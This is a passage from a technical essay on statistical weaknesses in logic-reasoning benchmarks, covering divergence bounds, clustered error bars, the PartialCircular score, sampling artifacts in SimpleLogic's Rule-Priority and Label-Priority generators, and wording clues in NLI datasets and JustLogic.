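DivLogicEval has the lowest divergence of the classical logic benchmarks, at 1.87. If we treat that figure as a divergence between items and assume it is in nats, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 97 points, which excludes almost nothing. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that the inequality is uninformative from 2 nats upward. FOLIO and all four benchmarks with short word lists are in that range. The same paper gives an alternative, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality,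 TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), which lowers the limit for 1.87 nats to 92 points.

The limit is so high because errors nearly that large are possible. If a test uses only one phrasing, and that phrasing makes up 15.4% of the target, the divergence is ln(1/0.154), or 1.87 nats. A model that is always right on this phrasing and always wrong on the others scores 100% on the test but about 15% on the target, an error of 85 points. A model that is 80% accurate on every phrasing scores 80% on both, so its error is zero at the same divergence.

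Moreover, 1.87 is a divergence between word frequencies, which ignore word order, and not between items. If every rule in the test follows the pattern "If the pump is old, the valve is loose" and every rule in the target follows "The valve is loose if the pump is old", the word-level divergence is zero and the item-level divergence is infinite. A model could do much better on one order than on the other despite the identical word frequencies. Because a single word drawn from an item holds less information than the whole item, the word-level divergence is a lower bound on the item-level divergence when items are equally long, but Pinsker's inequality requires an upper bound.

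To find out how far a score is off, researchers have to measure the accuracies aₖ by giving models the same problems in different words.

### Error bars when items share a template

The sampling principle also asks for independent items. Breaking that requirement affects the precision of a score even when the average is right.

For n independent items and an accuracy of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 items and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends about 2.5 points either side of the score. Items made from one template are not independent. A model that misreads "All … people are …" will tend to get many of those items wrong, so the hundredth item adds little information beyond the first few.

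*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the standard correction from survey research to safety tests whose prompts come from a modest number of templates. The correction divides the number of items by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same template. The correlation is 0 if sharing a template makes no difference, and 1 if the model always gets a template's items all right or all wrong. The table shows the effect for ρ = 0.1 and an accuracy of 80%.

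| Items | Templates | Design effect | Equivalent independent items | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.9 | 526 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10.9 | 92 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,001 | 100 | 4.0 |

With ten templates, increasing the number of items from 1,000 to 100,000 adds about as much information as eight independent items would. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 100 here, however many items are generated.

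In practice nobody knows ρ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a formula that estimates the correlation from the scores themselves:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items from the same cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs in both orders. A pair adds to the error when both scores are above average or both are below it. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which puts the same maths questions in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10, so clustering does not always matter much.

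*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel to templated logic. It presents a benchmark that tests whether models can choose the right repair for a fault in industrial equipment. A program generated its 5,180 questions from 118 rules written by engineers, about 44 questions per rule. When the researchers calculated 95% intervals from the 118 rule averages instead of from single questions, the intervals were 3.2 times as wide, at plus or minus 4.1 points instead of 1.3. Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by about two points. If the two models were equally good, the chance of a gap at least that large would be 15% according to a test on single questions and 51% according to a test on rules.

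De Silva and colleagues also report that the 5,180 questions provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones, which looks too pessimistic. That figure depends on a ρ of 0.896. With a correlation that high, models would get nearly all or nearly none of a typical rule's questions right, but accuracy was exactly 0% or 100% in only 7.3% of the combinations of rule and model, and its standard deviation across rules was about 22 points. For a model that is 75% accurate overall, that spread implies a ρ of roughly 0.24. The intervals would then be about 3.3 times as wide, close to the 3.2 that De Silva and colleagues measured directly, and the questions would provide as much information as about 460 independent ones.

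*evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such error bars, describes every routine in it as decades old, but applying these routines to a logic benchmark takes some thought. Most RuleTaker items mix templates, so each belongs to more than one cluster. Items that share a logical form may also be correlated. And the method treats the templates in the test as a random sample of the ways people phrase things, although a designer picked them by hand.

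Clustered standard errors don't correct for bias either. If every item comes from the same template, there is only one cluster, and Miller's formula gives a standard error of exactly zero because the deviations from the average sum to zero. In the earlier example, where the test reports 95% and the target value is 83%, the data include no items with the other phrasings, so no formula for the error bar can account for them.

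Miller advises comparing two models by taking the difference in their scores on each item, which removes the variation due to some items being harder for both. This removes bias only if a change of phrasing lowers both models' scores by the same number of points.

### Answer order and PartialCircular

Scores also vary because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. NIST compared two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One was about simple tables, and the other, Formal Fallacies, was about whether arguments are valid. Models answered a given question less consistently on Formal Fallacies, but its questions differed less from each other in difficulty. Averaging repeated attempts at each question reduces the effect of inconsistent answers on the score, so it should help more on Formal Fallacies.

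Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, which is that a model may favour an option for its position. DivLogicEval has four options per question, and Chung and colleagues score it in two ways that take this into account. Both present each question four times, moving the options round by one place each time. The existing Circular score gives credit only if the model picks the right option all four times. Chung and colleagues add PartialCircular, which gives partial credit:

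PartialCircular = (c/4) × (1 + Σ p(o) log₄ p(o))

Here c is the number of correct answers out of four, and p(o) is the share of the four answers that were option o, regardless of its position. The sum is zero when the model chooses the same option every time and −1 when it chooses each option once.

In the worked example, the correct option is o₁ and the model picks o₁, o₁, o₃ and o₄, so c = 2 and the shares are ½, 0, ¼ and ¼. The sum is −¼ − ¼ − ¼ = −¾, so the score is ½ × (1 − ¾) = 0.125. The table compares this with other sets of answers.

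| Options picked (o₁ is right) | Share correct | Circular | PartialCircular |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₁, o₁, o₁, o₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| o₁, o₁, o₁, o₂ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.446 |
| o₁, o₁, o₃, o₄ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| o₁, o₂, o₂, o₂ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.149 |
| o₁, o₂, o₃, o₄ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a model that always answers "A", and its score of zero seems right. The score in the row above is harder to defend. The formula gives credit for consistency even in a wrong answer, so a model that picks the same wrong option three times out of four scores higher than one that is right twice. Chung and colleagues also describe a version with an adjustable penalty, which gives the plain share of correct answers when the penalty is set to zero.

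One of their arguments for PartialCircular is that it varies less between runs. They ran Gemini 1.0 Pro five times and compared the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The means and standard deviations below are calculated from the five published scores.

| Score | Gemini mean | Standard deviation (points) | Coefficient of variation | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
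| Accuracy | 31.3 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 32.2 |
| Circular | 8.1 | 0.5 | 6.3% | 12.3 |
| PartialCircular | 18.4 | 0.5 | 3.1% | 22.1 |

Circular and PartialCircular vary by the same small number of points. Circular's variation is twice as large relative to its mean only because its mean is so low. How well a score ranks models depends on the gap between them relative to this variation. GPT-4's lead over Gemini's mean is about 0.9 standard deviations by accuracy, 8 by Circular and 7 by PartialCircular. Both rotating scores therefore separate the models far better than accuracy does, and PartialCircular has no clear advantage over Circular here. The comparison covers one pair of models, with a single figure for GPT-4. All five Gemini runs also used the same 900 questions, so the variation doesn't include the effect of which questions were chosen. For accuracy, that effect amounts to a standard error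 of about 1.6 points even if the questions are independent.

Neither score corrects for narrow language. Reordering the options leaves the premises, vocabulary and sentence patterns unchanged, and the overall score still weights each phrasing by its share of the test. Suppose the model that scores 95% on "If … then …" and 75% on everything else never changes its answer when the options move. Its PartialCircular score for each phrasing then equals its accuracy on that phrasing, and its overall score on the test is still 95%, while the target value is 83%.

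## Statistical clues left by the way problems are sampled

A generator chooses facts and rules before it chooses any words, and this first step can leave artifacts of its own. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on one set of logic problems and tested it on another with the same template and vocabulary. Its accuracy on the deepest problems fell from 95.5% to 57.3%. Google released BERT in 2018, and it is tiny by current standards, so the result is only of historical interest as a measure of what models can do. But the artifacts are in the problems, so a new benchmark can contain them too.

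### SimpleLogic

Zhang and colleagues called their family of problems SimpleLogic. Every problem is about Alice, and a typical rule is "If messy and hypocritical and lonely, then shiny." Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, with at most four rules per adjective and one to three conditions per rule. The adjectives are arbitrary symbols, so "tender" may imply "hypocritical". The answer is True if the rules and facts prove that Alice has the property in question, and False otherwise. Proofs take up to six steps.

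Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT is large enough for such a test, so its size could not explain a failure. A BERT with n layers can, with the right parameter values, solve every SimpleLogic problem of up to n − 2 steps. With these values, the first layer turns the text into a list of rules, and each later layer applies all the rules once to the facts proved so far, as RuleTaker's prover does.

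Within a layer, the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, gives each condition a value between 0.8 and 1 if its adjective is already proved and between 0 and 0.2 if not. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true. The layer then adds up the three values and calculates

10 × [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)]

where s is the sum and ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Three true conditions add up to at least 2.4, which makes the result 1, and the rule's conclusion counts as proved. With one false condition the sum is at most 2.2 and the result is 0.

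The standard BERT has twelve layers. When Zhang and colleagues set its parameters by hand in this way, it solved every problem of up to ten steps. The proof shows that BERT can implement a correct solver, but not that training on examples will produce one.

### Rule-Priority and Label-Priority

If every possible problem had the same chance of being sampled, over 99.99% of the sampled problems would have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules, because there are vastly more ways to choose 120 rules than 20. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two samplers that vary the size of the problems.

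Rule-Priority (RP) writes the rules first and finds out the answer afterwards:

1. Draw the number of adjectives, then the adjectives themselves.
2. Draw the number of rules and the number of facts.
3. For each rule, pick one to three adjectives at random as conditions and another as the conclusion.
4. Pick the facts and the question at random.
5. Run a prover to get the label.

Label-Priority (LP) decides the answers first and writes rules that agree with them:

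1. Draw the adjectives and the number of rules as before.
2. Arrange the adjectives in layers and give each one a random label, True or False.
3. For each adjective above the first layer, write a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and have the same label as the adjective.
4. Add random rules up to the chosen number, leaving out any that would derive a False adjective from True ones.
5. Use the True adjectives of the first layer as the facts, and pick the question at random.

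Both samplers can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, but with very different probabilities. Zhang and colleagues drew 80,000 problems per proof depth from each sampler and trained one BERT model on each sampler's problems. The table gives accuracy in percent by depth. LP* in the last column is a slightly altered Label-Priority sampler that tends to allow more alternative proofs.

| Proof depth | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP | Trained on both, tested on LP* |
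|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 55.2 |

The same rules of logic apply to every test set, so a model that had learned them would do equally well on each. A model trained on problems from both samplers scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new problems from those samplers, but 55.2% on LP*.

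Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. The first two columns suggest a weaker conclusion, since the RP model still scored 96% on three-step problems from the other sampler. It may have learned a procedure that works for a few steps and guessed on longer problems.

The LP model's results on RP are odder, because accuracy falls to 53.0% at depth 2 and then rises as the proofs get longer. This is hard to explain if the model is attempting a proof. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) noticed in *Reasoning in Transformers* that the share of False answers in this dataset rises with depth. A model biased towards answering False would therefore score higher on deeper problems without reasoning any better. The imbalance also makes 50% a slightly inaccurate baseline for guessing at depth 6.

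Enström and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment and found the same pattern, with somewhat different numbers. Their RP model scored 95.9% at depth 6 on problems from its own sampler and 50.0% on LP problems.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Entailment is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Suppose Alice is tender and the only rule is "If tender, then hypocritical". "Alice is hypocritical" is True and stays True whatever rules the generator adds. "Alice is dull" is False, but adding the rule "If hypocritical, then dull" would make it True. Since extra rules can turn a False answer into a True one but not the reverse, the answer is more likely to be True in a problem with many random rules.

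The effect is large in Rule-Priority. True and False are about equally common among problems with 38 rules, but 92.7% of problems with 80 rules have the answer True. A model that used only the number of rules or the length of the text would do well on the 80-rule problems.

Zhang and colleagues give a second, less obvious example, the branching factor. It is the average number of adjectives per rule, with each fact counted as a rule containing one adjective:

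branching factor = (number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

A problem's branching factor is the number of facts plus the total length of the rules, divided by the number of facts and rules. A rule's length counts its conclusion as well as its conditions. For example, a problem with two facts and the rules "If tender, then hypocritical" and "If smart and cautious, then sad" has a branching factor of (2 + 2 + 3)/(2 + 2) = 1.75. Rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy, so in Rule-Priority problems a higher branching factor makes a True label less likely.

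They also argue that, because of monotonicity, such patterns appear in any logic dataset not deliberately built to avoid them. Monotonicity alone doesn't fully support this claim, because it concerns the effect of adding rules to a fixed problem, whereas a correlation across a dataset also depends on which problems the sampler produces. Label-Priority fixes every label before it adds its random rules, and those rules can't change the labels, so the correlation in its data must have another source.

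In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) measured several of these correlations in their own versions of the two datasets. A positive correlation means the feature is associated with the answer True.

| Feature | Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | 0.416 |
| Number of facts | 0.123 | −0.171 |
| Rules per fact | −0.139 | 0.437 |
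| Rules whose conclusion is the question | 0.486 | 0.090 |

A correlation of 0.486 is substantial, since a two-valued clue with that correlation would give the right answer 74% of the time if both values and both labels were equally common. For two of the four features, the correlation with the label changes sign between the samplers. A model trained on LP could learn to answer True when there are many rules per fact, which would lower its score on RP. This is a plausible reason for the failures in the cross-tests, but correlations in the data do not establish which features BERT used.

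### Balancing the labels and what it costs

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of Rule-Priority in which True and False are equally common at each number of rules up to 80. About 90% of the original problems have 80 or fewer rules.

| Trained on | Tested on RP, depth 6 | Tested on balanced RP, depth 6 | Tested on LP, depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
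| RP | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced RP | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The original model lost 7.2 points on the balanced problems. Zhang and colleagues say that only its use of the number of rules can explain the loss. But the balanced problems seem to be a little harder anyway, because the model trained on them also scored 2.6 points lower on them than on ordinary RP. Balancing the number of rules also weakens any clue that goes with it, such as text length, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

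The gain from 57.3% to 68.1% on Label-Priority is better evidence that removing a clue helps a model learn something more general. When Enström and colleagues repeated the experiment, the gain was smaller, from 50.0% to 57.2%. In both cases the balanced model still scored far lower than it did on problems from its own sampler, so the number of rules explains only part of the failure.

Balancing by throwing problems away is expensive. Suppose the sampler produces N problems with 80 rules, and a share p of them have the more common answer. There are (1 − p)N problems with the other answer. Keeping all of those and an equal number of the rest leaves 2(1 − p)N. To end up with N balanced problems, the sampler has to produce k times as many to begin with, where

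k × 2(1 − p)N = N, so k = 1/(2(1 − p))

For 80 rules p is 0.927, so k is 6.8. To keep the original mix of problem sizes in the balanced set, the whole set must use the k of the most unbalanced size. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten times as many problems as they needed, or 5.6 million, which took 20 hours on a 40-core computer. Extending the balance to 110 rules would have required more than 100 times as many.

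Balancing several features at once is harder, because together they predict the answer better than any one of them does. Zhang and colleagues calculated the cost for one combination:

| Problems with | Share with the answer True | k from the formula | k as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65–2.75 | 0.975 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65–2.75, 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

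The small difference in the first row is probably due to rounding. In the second row, a fairly high branching factor makes True more likely, the opposite of its usual effect. This is probably because 15 facts lower the average so much that a problem needs about 85 rules of average length to reach 2.7. Anyone who balanced the features one at a time would miss this interaction.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such clues is infeasible, since there is no complete list of them and each one added multiplies the computation required. This is convincing for a training set of half a million problems, but a test set is much smaller. Even at k = 55.6, a test of 1,000 items would need only 55,600 candidates, which would take about 12 minutes on their computer. Other combinations may be more lopsided than this one, but a benchmark designer can still balance many features.

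A designer can avoid this waste by asking two questions about each set of premises, one with the answer True and one with the answer False. The number of rules, number of facts and branching factor are then the same for both questions, so none of them can predict the answer. Sanyal and colleagues do something similar in RobustLR, using negation to control how many True and False statements accompany each set of premises. Pairing questions this way has no effect on clues that involve the question itself, such as the number of rules that have it as their conclusion. That number was the strongest clue in Vompa and Tammet's Rule-Priority data.

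Vompa and Tammet instead edit each problem into a near-copy with the opposite answer. To make a False problem True, their program adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion. To make a True problem False, it removes rules or facts until the proof fails, usually replacing them with similar but useless ones. With the copies included, the correlation for the number of rules falls from 0.277 to 0.019 in Rule-Priority, and the one for rules that conclude the question falls from 0.486 to 0.131.

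Although these averages are low, the correlation for the number of rules among the edited Rule-Priority problems is −0.247, almost the reverse of the original correlation. Vompa and Tammet point out that a model could learn to recognise edited problems and apply the opposite rule of thumb to them.

### Why better wording does not help

All these clues are in the problems' logical forms, so rewording the problems doesn't remove them. If someone rewrote RP's 80-rule problems as insurance clauses, with a different phrasing for every rule, 92.7% of the answers would still be True.

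The number of rules still predicts the answer in Vompa and Tammet's experiments, where the input is a sequence of symbols with no English.

Even if varied prose made the rules harder to count, the length of the text would still predict their number well. Measures of how narrow the language is also fail to detect the problem, since RP and LP use the same 150 adjectives and the same template.

### Larger models and written reasoning

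BERT had to answer immediately. Current models usually write out their reasoning first, and several teams have studied whether this removes the shortcut.

Enström and colleagues trained BART, a text-generating model similar in size to BERT, to write a whole proof before its answer. When trained on Rule-Priority, it scored 75.2% on Label-Priority over all depths, while their BERT scored 84.7%. Balancing the number of rules raised BART's score to 83.2%, which suggests that the model had still relied on that number as a clue even though it wrote proofs.

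They then trained BART to choose only the next rule, and a conventional program applied the rule and updated the facts. This system scored above 99.8% on every combination of samplers. The number of rules in a problem does not indicate which rule to apply next, so the shortcut was of little use. Much of the accuracy came from the program, though, because it kept track of the proof.

Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers from scratch on Rule-Priority (RP) problems of up to six steps. Their simplest model averaged 87.9% accuracy on RP and 56.8% on Label-Priority (LP) problems when it answered directly. The same design averaged 95.4% and 81.1% when it wrote out the steps. A better version, which could read the problem in both directions and was also trained on the edited copies, reached 97.4% on LP and 99.7% on LP*. Zhang and colleagues' RP model averaged 88.2% on LP over the same depths,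 though the two teams sorted problems by depth differently.

The edited copies also helped when Vompa and Tammet kept the number of training problems constant. Direct accuracy on LP rose from 76.9% to 85.1% over three runs, but the runs varied too much for this to be conclusive. The gain on longer proofs (seven to twelve steps) was more consistent, from 54.5% to 61.9%. The copies hurt the simplest model, which had no training on written steps, and its accuracy on RP itself fell from 87.9% to 55.7%. It had probably relied on the clues for most of its score and learned almost nothing once they were gone.

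*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports a similarly mixed result for finding paths through a graph, which is like following a chain of one-condition rules. Transformers learned the task when the training problems had the right distribution. Learning was harder on larger graphs, and neither using bigger models nor having them write out intermediate steps solved that.

Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025) report the closest follow-up on pretrained models in *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 problems from a third sampler, then tested them on simplified RP and LP problems with one condition per rule and at most three steps. They also prompted other models without fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy at depth 3, with each figure based on about 250 problems.

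| Model | Third sampler | RP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 97.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 96.4 | 94.0 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 97.6 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason in steps | 72.0 | 53.2 | 65.6 |
| o3-mini, prompted to reason in steps | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

In Ariyani and colleagues' own figures, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did about as well on RP and LP as on the third dataset, although they write that all the fine-tuned models did considerably worse on RP and LP. The model's accuracy on RP over all depths still fell from 99.0% to 93.2% when they added copies of ten premises, which cannot change which conclusions follow, and to 89.5% when they moved the facts to the front.

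The sensitivity to order may partly be another sampling artifact. The third sampler builds each problem sentence by sentence and discards any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones, which makes facts more common in some positions than in others.

### What carries over to prompted models

A prompted model that has never seen a generator's problems can't have learned that those with 80 rules are usually labelled True. BERT needed hundreds of thousands of labelled examples to learn such correlations. The cross-tests therefore have no direct equivalent for a prompted model, and a low score on Label-Priority may only mean that the problems are hard. When Vompa and Tammet prompted open models of around 30 billion parameters to answer directly, accuracy on Label-Priority was at chance from depth 2 onward. Qwen 3 scored above 90% on problems from both samplers when it could reason in steps.

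A prompted model can still learn a clue from worked examples in the prompt, or from a public dataset that was in its training data. The clue may also match a guess the model could make without training on the generator's problems, such as that most statements can probably be proved when the list of rules is long.

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) suspect that models use a problem's length to guess whether it has a solution. They asked models to choose dishes so that every guest got at least one of up to three wishes, or to report that no such menu exists. This is a version of 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. Adding guests can't make an unsolvable problem solvable, so a long guest list suggests that there is no solution. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models did well when there were few guests or very many relative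 to the number of dishes. In between, where length is a poor guide, their accuracy at finding a menu fell to about 10%.

Conventional solvers also need the most time on these problems, so the drop does not by itself show that the models use a shortcut. DeepSeek R1, which writes long chains of reasoning, did better on the hard problems than the other models did on the easy ones. It was also almost perfect on Horn-SAT, which uses the same general type of rules as SimpleLogic.

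Counting rules does not easily explain a score close to 100% from a model that has not trained on the generator. Always answering True would be right 92.7% of the time on RP's 80-rule problems but only about half the time on its 38-rule ones. o3-mini made few mistakes, and most seem to have come from the ordinary meanings of the words. It treated "podgy" and "overweight" as synonyms and "lively" and "listless" as opposites, although all four were unrelated properties in the generated problems.

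The flaw in the test still matters for a prompted model with a middling score. A model with a slight tendency to answer True would gain several points on the larger Rule-Priority problems and might outscore a model that reasons better. Reporting accuracy separately for True and False answers on problems with many rules would expose this and requires no new data.

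## Clues left by the wording of a question

The wording of a statement can also reveal its label. Researchers began studying such clues closely around 2018, in natural language inference (NLI). An NLI item has a premise and a hypothesis, and its three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral) correspond to True, False and Uncertain.

### Classifiers that see only the hypothesis

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, examined SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 items. Paid workers had created it by reading photo captions and writing one hypothesis to fit each label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the captions. It got 67.0% of the labels right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, whose premises come from several genres,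 the classifier got about 53% right.

The workers relied on a few shortcuts to write hypotheses. They often contradicted a caption by using "nobody" or "no", or by describing someone as asleep. For neutral hypotheses they added a purpose, and for entailed ones they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions included an example with the words "animals" and "outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most typical of the entailment label.

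A classifier like this is a partial-input baseline, meaning a model or rule that gets only part of each item. If it does better than always guessing the most common label, that part must contain a clue. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested such classifiers on ten datasets and found clues in six. One of the six, SPR, had sentence pairs made from templates, so no worker's writing habits were involved. The classifier scored 86.6% on it, while the best published model, which also used the premises, scored 80.6%. Hypotheses written by language models contain clues too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, which suggests that the models' hypotheses contain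 similar patterns.

Some clues appear only when the two parts of an item are compared. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MultiNLI training items in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Of these, 2,158 were labeled entailment and only 261 were not. A model could learn to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis contains no new words. It would then wrongly conclude that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor."

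To test whether models had learned the rule, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 items from templates. In half of them, the rule or one of two narrower versions of it gives the wrong answer. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, mostly scored below 10% on that half, where guessing would give 50%. These models are long out of date, but the experiment is still a good example of how to test whether a model uses a clue, which a partial-input baseline cannot do.

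### The clues in JustLogic

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Chen and colleagues report strong clues in their own benchmark, JustLogic, whose generator puts real sentences into machine-made arguments. Here is an item in JustLogic's style. The premises are "Once we know that relics are artifacts, we also know that fertilizers contain phosphorus" and "The claim that relics are artifacts holds true." The generator can then ask about one of three kinds of statement:

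| Label | Statement |
|---|---|
| True | The claim that fertilizers contain phosphorus holds true. |
| False | The claim that fertilizers contain phosphorus does not reflect reality. |
| Uncertain | Fertilizers improve soil. |

A True statement is the argument's conclusion and a False one negates that conclusion, so both repeat a proposition from the paragraph. For an Uncertain statement, the generator picks another sentence on the same topic from its store. The longest run of words that a statement shares with its paragraph averages 10.4 words for True, 10.3 for False and 2.5 for Uncertain.

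The statements also differ in their packaging. The generator nearly always puts True and False statements into a template such as "The claim that … holds true", but it often leaves Uncertain ones bare. The share with a template is 94.2% for True, 99.1% for False and 37.9% for Uncertain. A rule that answers Uncertain whenever the template is missing therefore separates Uncertain from the other two labels with an accuracy of

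0.328 × 94.2 + 0.323 × 99.1 + 0.349 × 62.1 = 84.6%

where the weights are the shares of the three labels in the test set. The rule never looks at the premises.

Negation helps to separate True from False. The generator negates a conclusion with a probability of 0.3, so about 70% of True statements should be positive and about 70% of False ones negative. Chen and colleagues combine this with the overlap between statement and paragraph in one rule:

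1. If the statement's proposition does not occur in the paragraph, answer Uncertain.
2. If it does occur and the statement uses a negation template, answer False.
3. Otherwise, answer True.

They compared the rule with several simple classifiers on the 1,050 test questions. The classifiers count words, and most give rarer words more weight.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Overlap rule, using the generator's symbols | 79.6 |
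| Overlap rule, using the text alone | 71.8 |
| Template rule, statement only | 66.4 |
| Trained classifier, statement only | 63.2 |
| Trained classifier, paragraph and statement (weighted words) | 38.4 |
| Trained classifier, paragraph and statement (plain word counts) | 37.0 |
| Always "Uncertain" | 35.0 |

When the rule uses the generator's symbols to look up which proposition each sentence expresses, it scores higher than seven of the ten language models that Chen and colleagues tested. A model taking the test has no access to those symbols, but the version of the rule that matches raw text still scores higher than six of the ten. A language model could probably recognise a repeated sentence more reliably than that version does.

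The trained classifiers did much worse when they were given the paragraph as well as the statement, probably because they pool all the words and so can't distinguish "holds true" in the statement from "holds true" in a premise. They also can't represent a match between the statement and a premise. A designer who ran only these full-text classifiers would have concluded that JustLogic was nearly free of clues.

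### Where the overlap rule is good logic

Part of the overlap rule is valid reasoning. If consistent premises never mention whether fertilizers improve soil, they can't settle it, so a careful reasoner would answer Uncertain. Chen and colleagues checked with truth tables that the premises are consistent in all 7,000 items.

The other half of the rule is flawed. Without the second premise, the example would still mention that fertilizers contain phosphorus but would no longer prove it. The rule's error rate implies that only about 20 of the 367 Uncertain statements in JustLogic's test set repeat a proposition from the paragraph. A model can therefore do well on the Uncertain label without noticing when a proposition is mentioned but unproved.

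The same problem arises in fact-checking datasets that have a "not enough information" label. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained a small language model, DeBERTa, on scientific claims and varied only the evidence paired with this label. They then tested it on 54 claims with on-topic evidence that human checkers had judged insufficient. After training with unrelated evidence, the model labelled 21.6% of these claims correctly and most of the rest as supported. After training with closely related but insufficient passages, it labelled 69.1% correctly.

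Models that have not been fine-tuned may not have this weakness. Qiu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B handled the difficult cases well when they only prompted it, but failed after they fine-tuned it on items with a placeholder instead of evidence. A prompted model's high score on JustLogic's Uncertain items could therefore reflect a real ability to recognise missing support, but those items are too easy to confirm this.

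### Do the models use the clues?

Chen and colleagues re-scored every model on two subsets, one containing only questions labelled True or False and the other only questions that the overlap rule gets wrong. All models could reason in steps. The table's last column, which is not theirs, gives each model's expected score on the second subset, based on its accuracy on the three labels. That column omits DeepSeek R1, o1-mini and Qwen 14B because they answered 350 questions each, and o1 because it answered only 70.

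| | All questions | True and False only | Where the rule fails | Predicted from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 83.2 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 75.7 | 73.8 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 66.2 | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.9 | 63.3 | 68.4 | – |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 52.1 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 62.0 | 47.5 | 47.3 | – |
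| Qwen 14B (R1 Distill) | 61.7 | 47.9 | 47.3 | – |
| Llama3-8B | 57.8 | 52.4 | 55.1 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8 | 29.0 | 43.5 | 35.1 |
| People | 73.0 | 67.9 | 77.8 | – |

Where the rule fails, GPT-5.5's score drops by 5.6 points and Llama3-70B's by 15.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that the clues substantially inflate the weaker models' scores but have little effect on the strongest model's.

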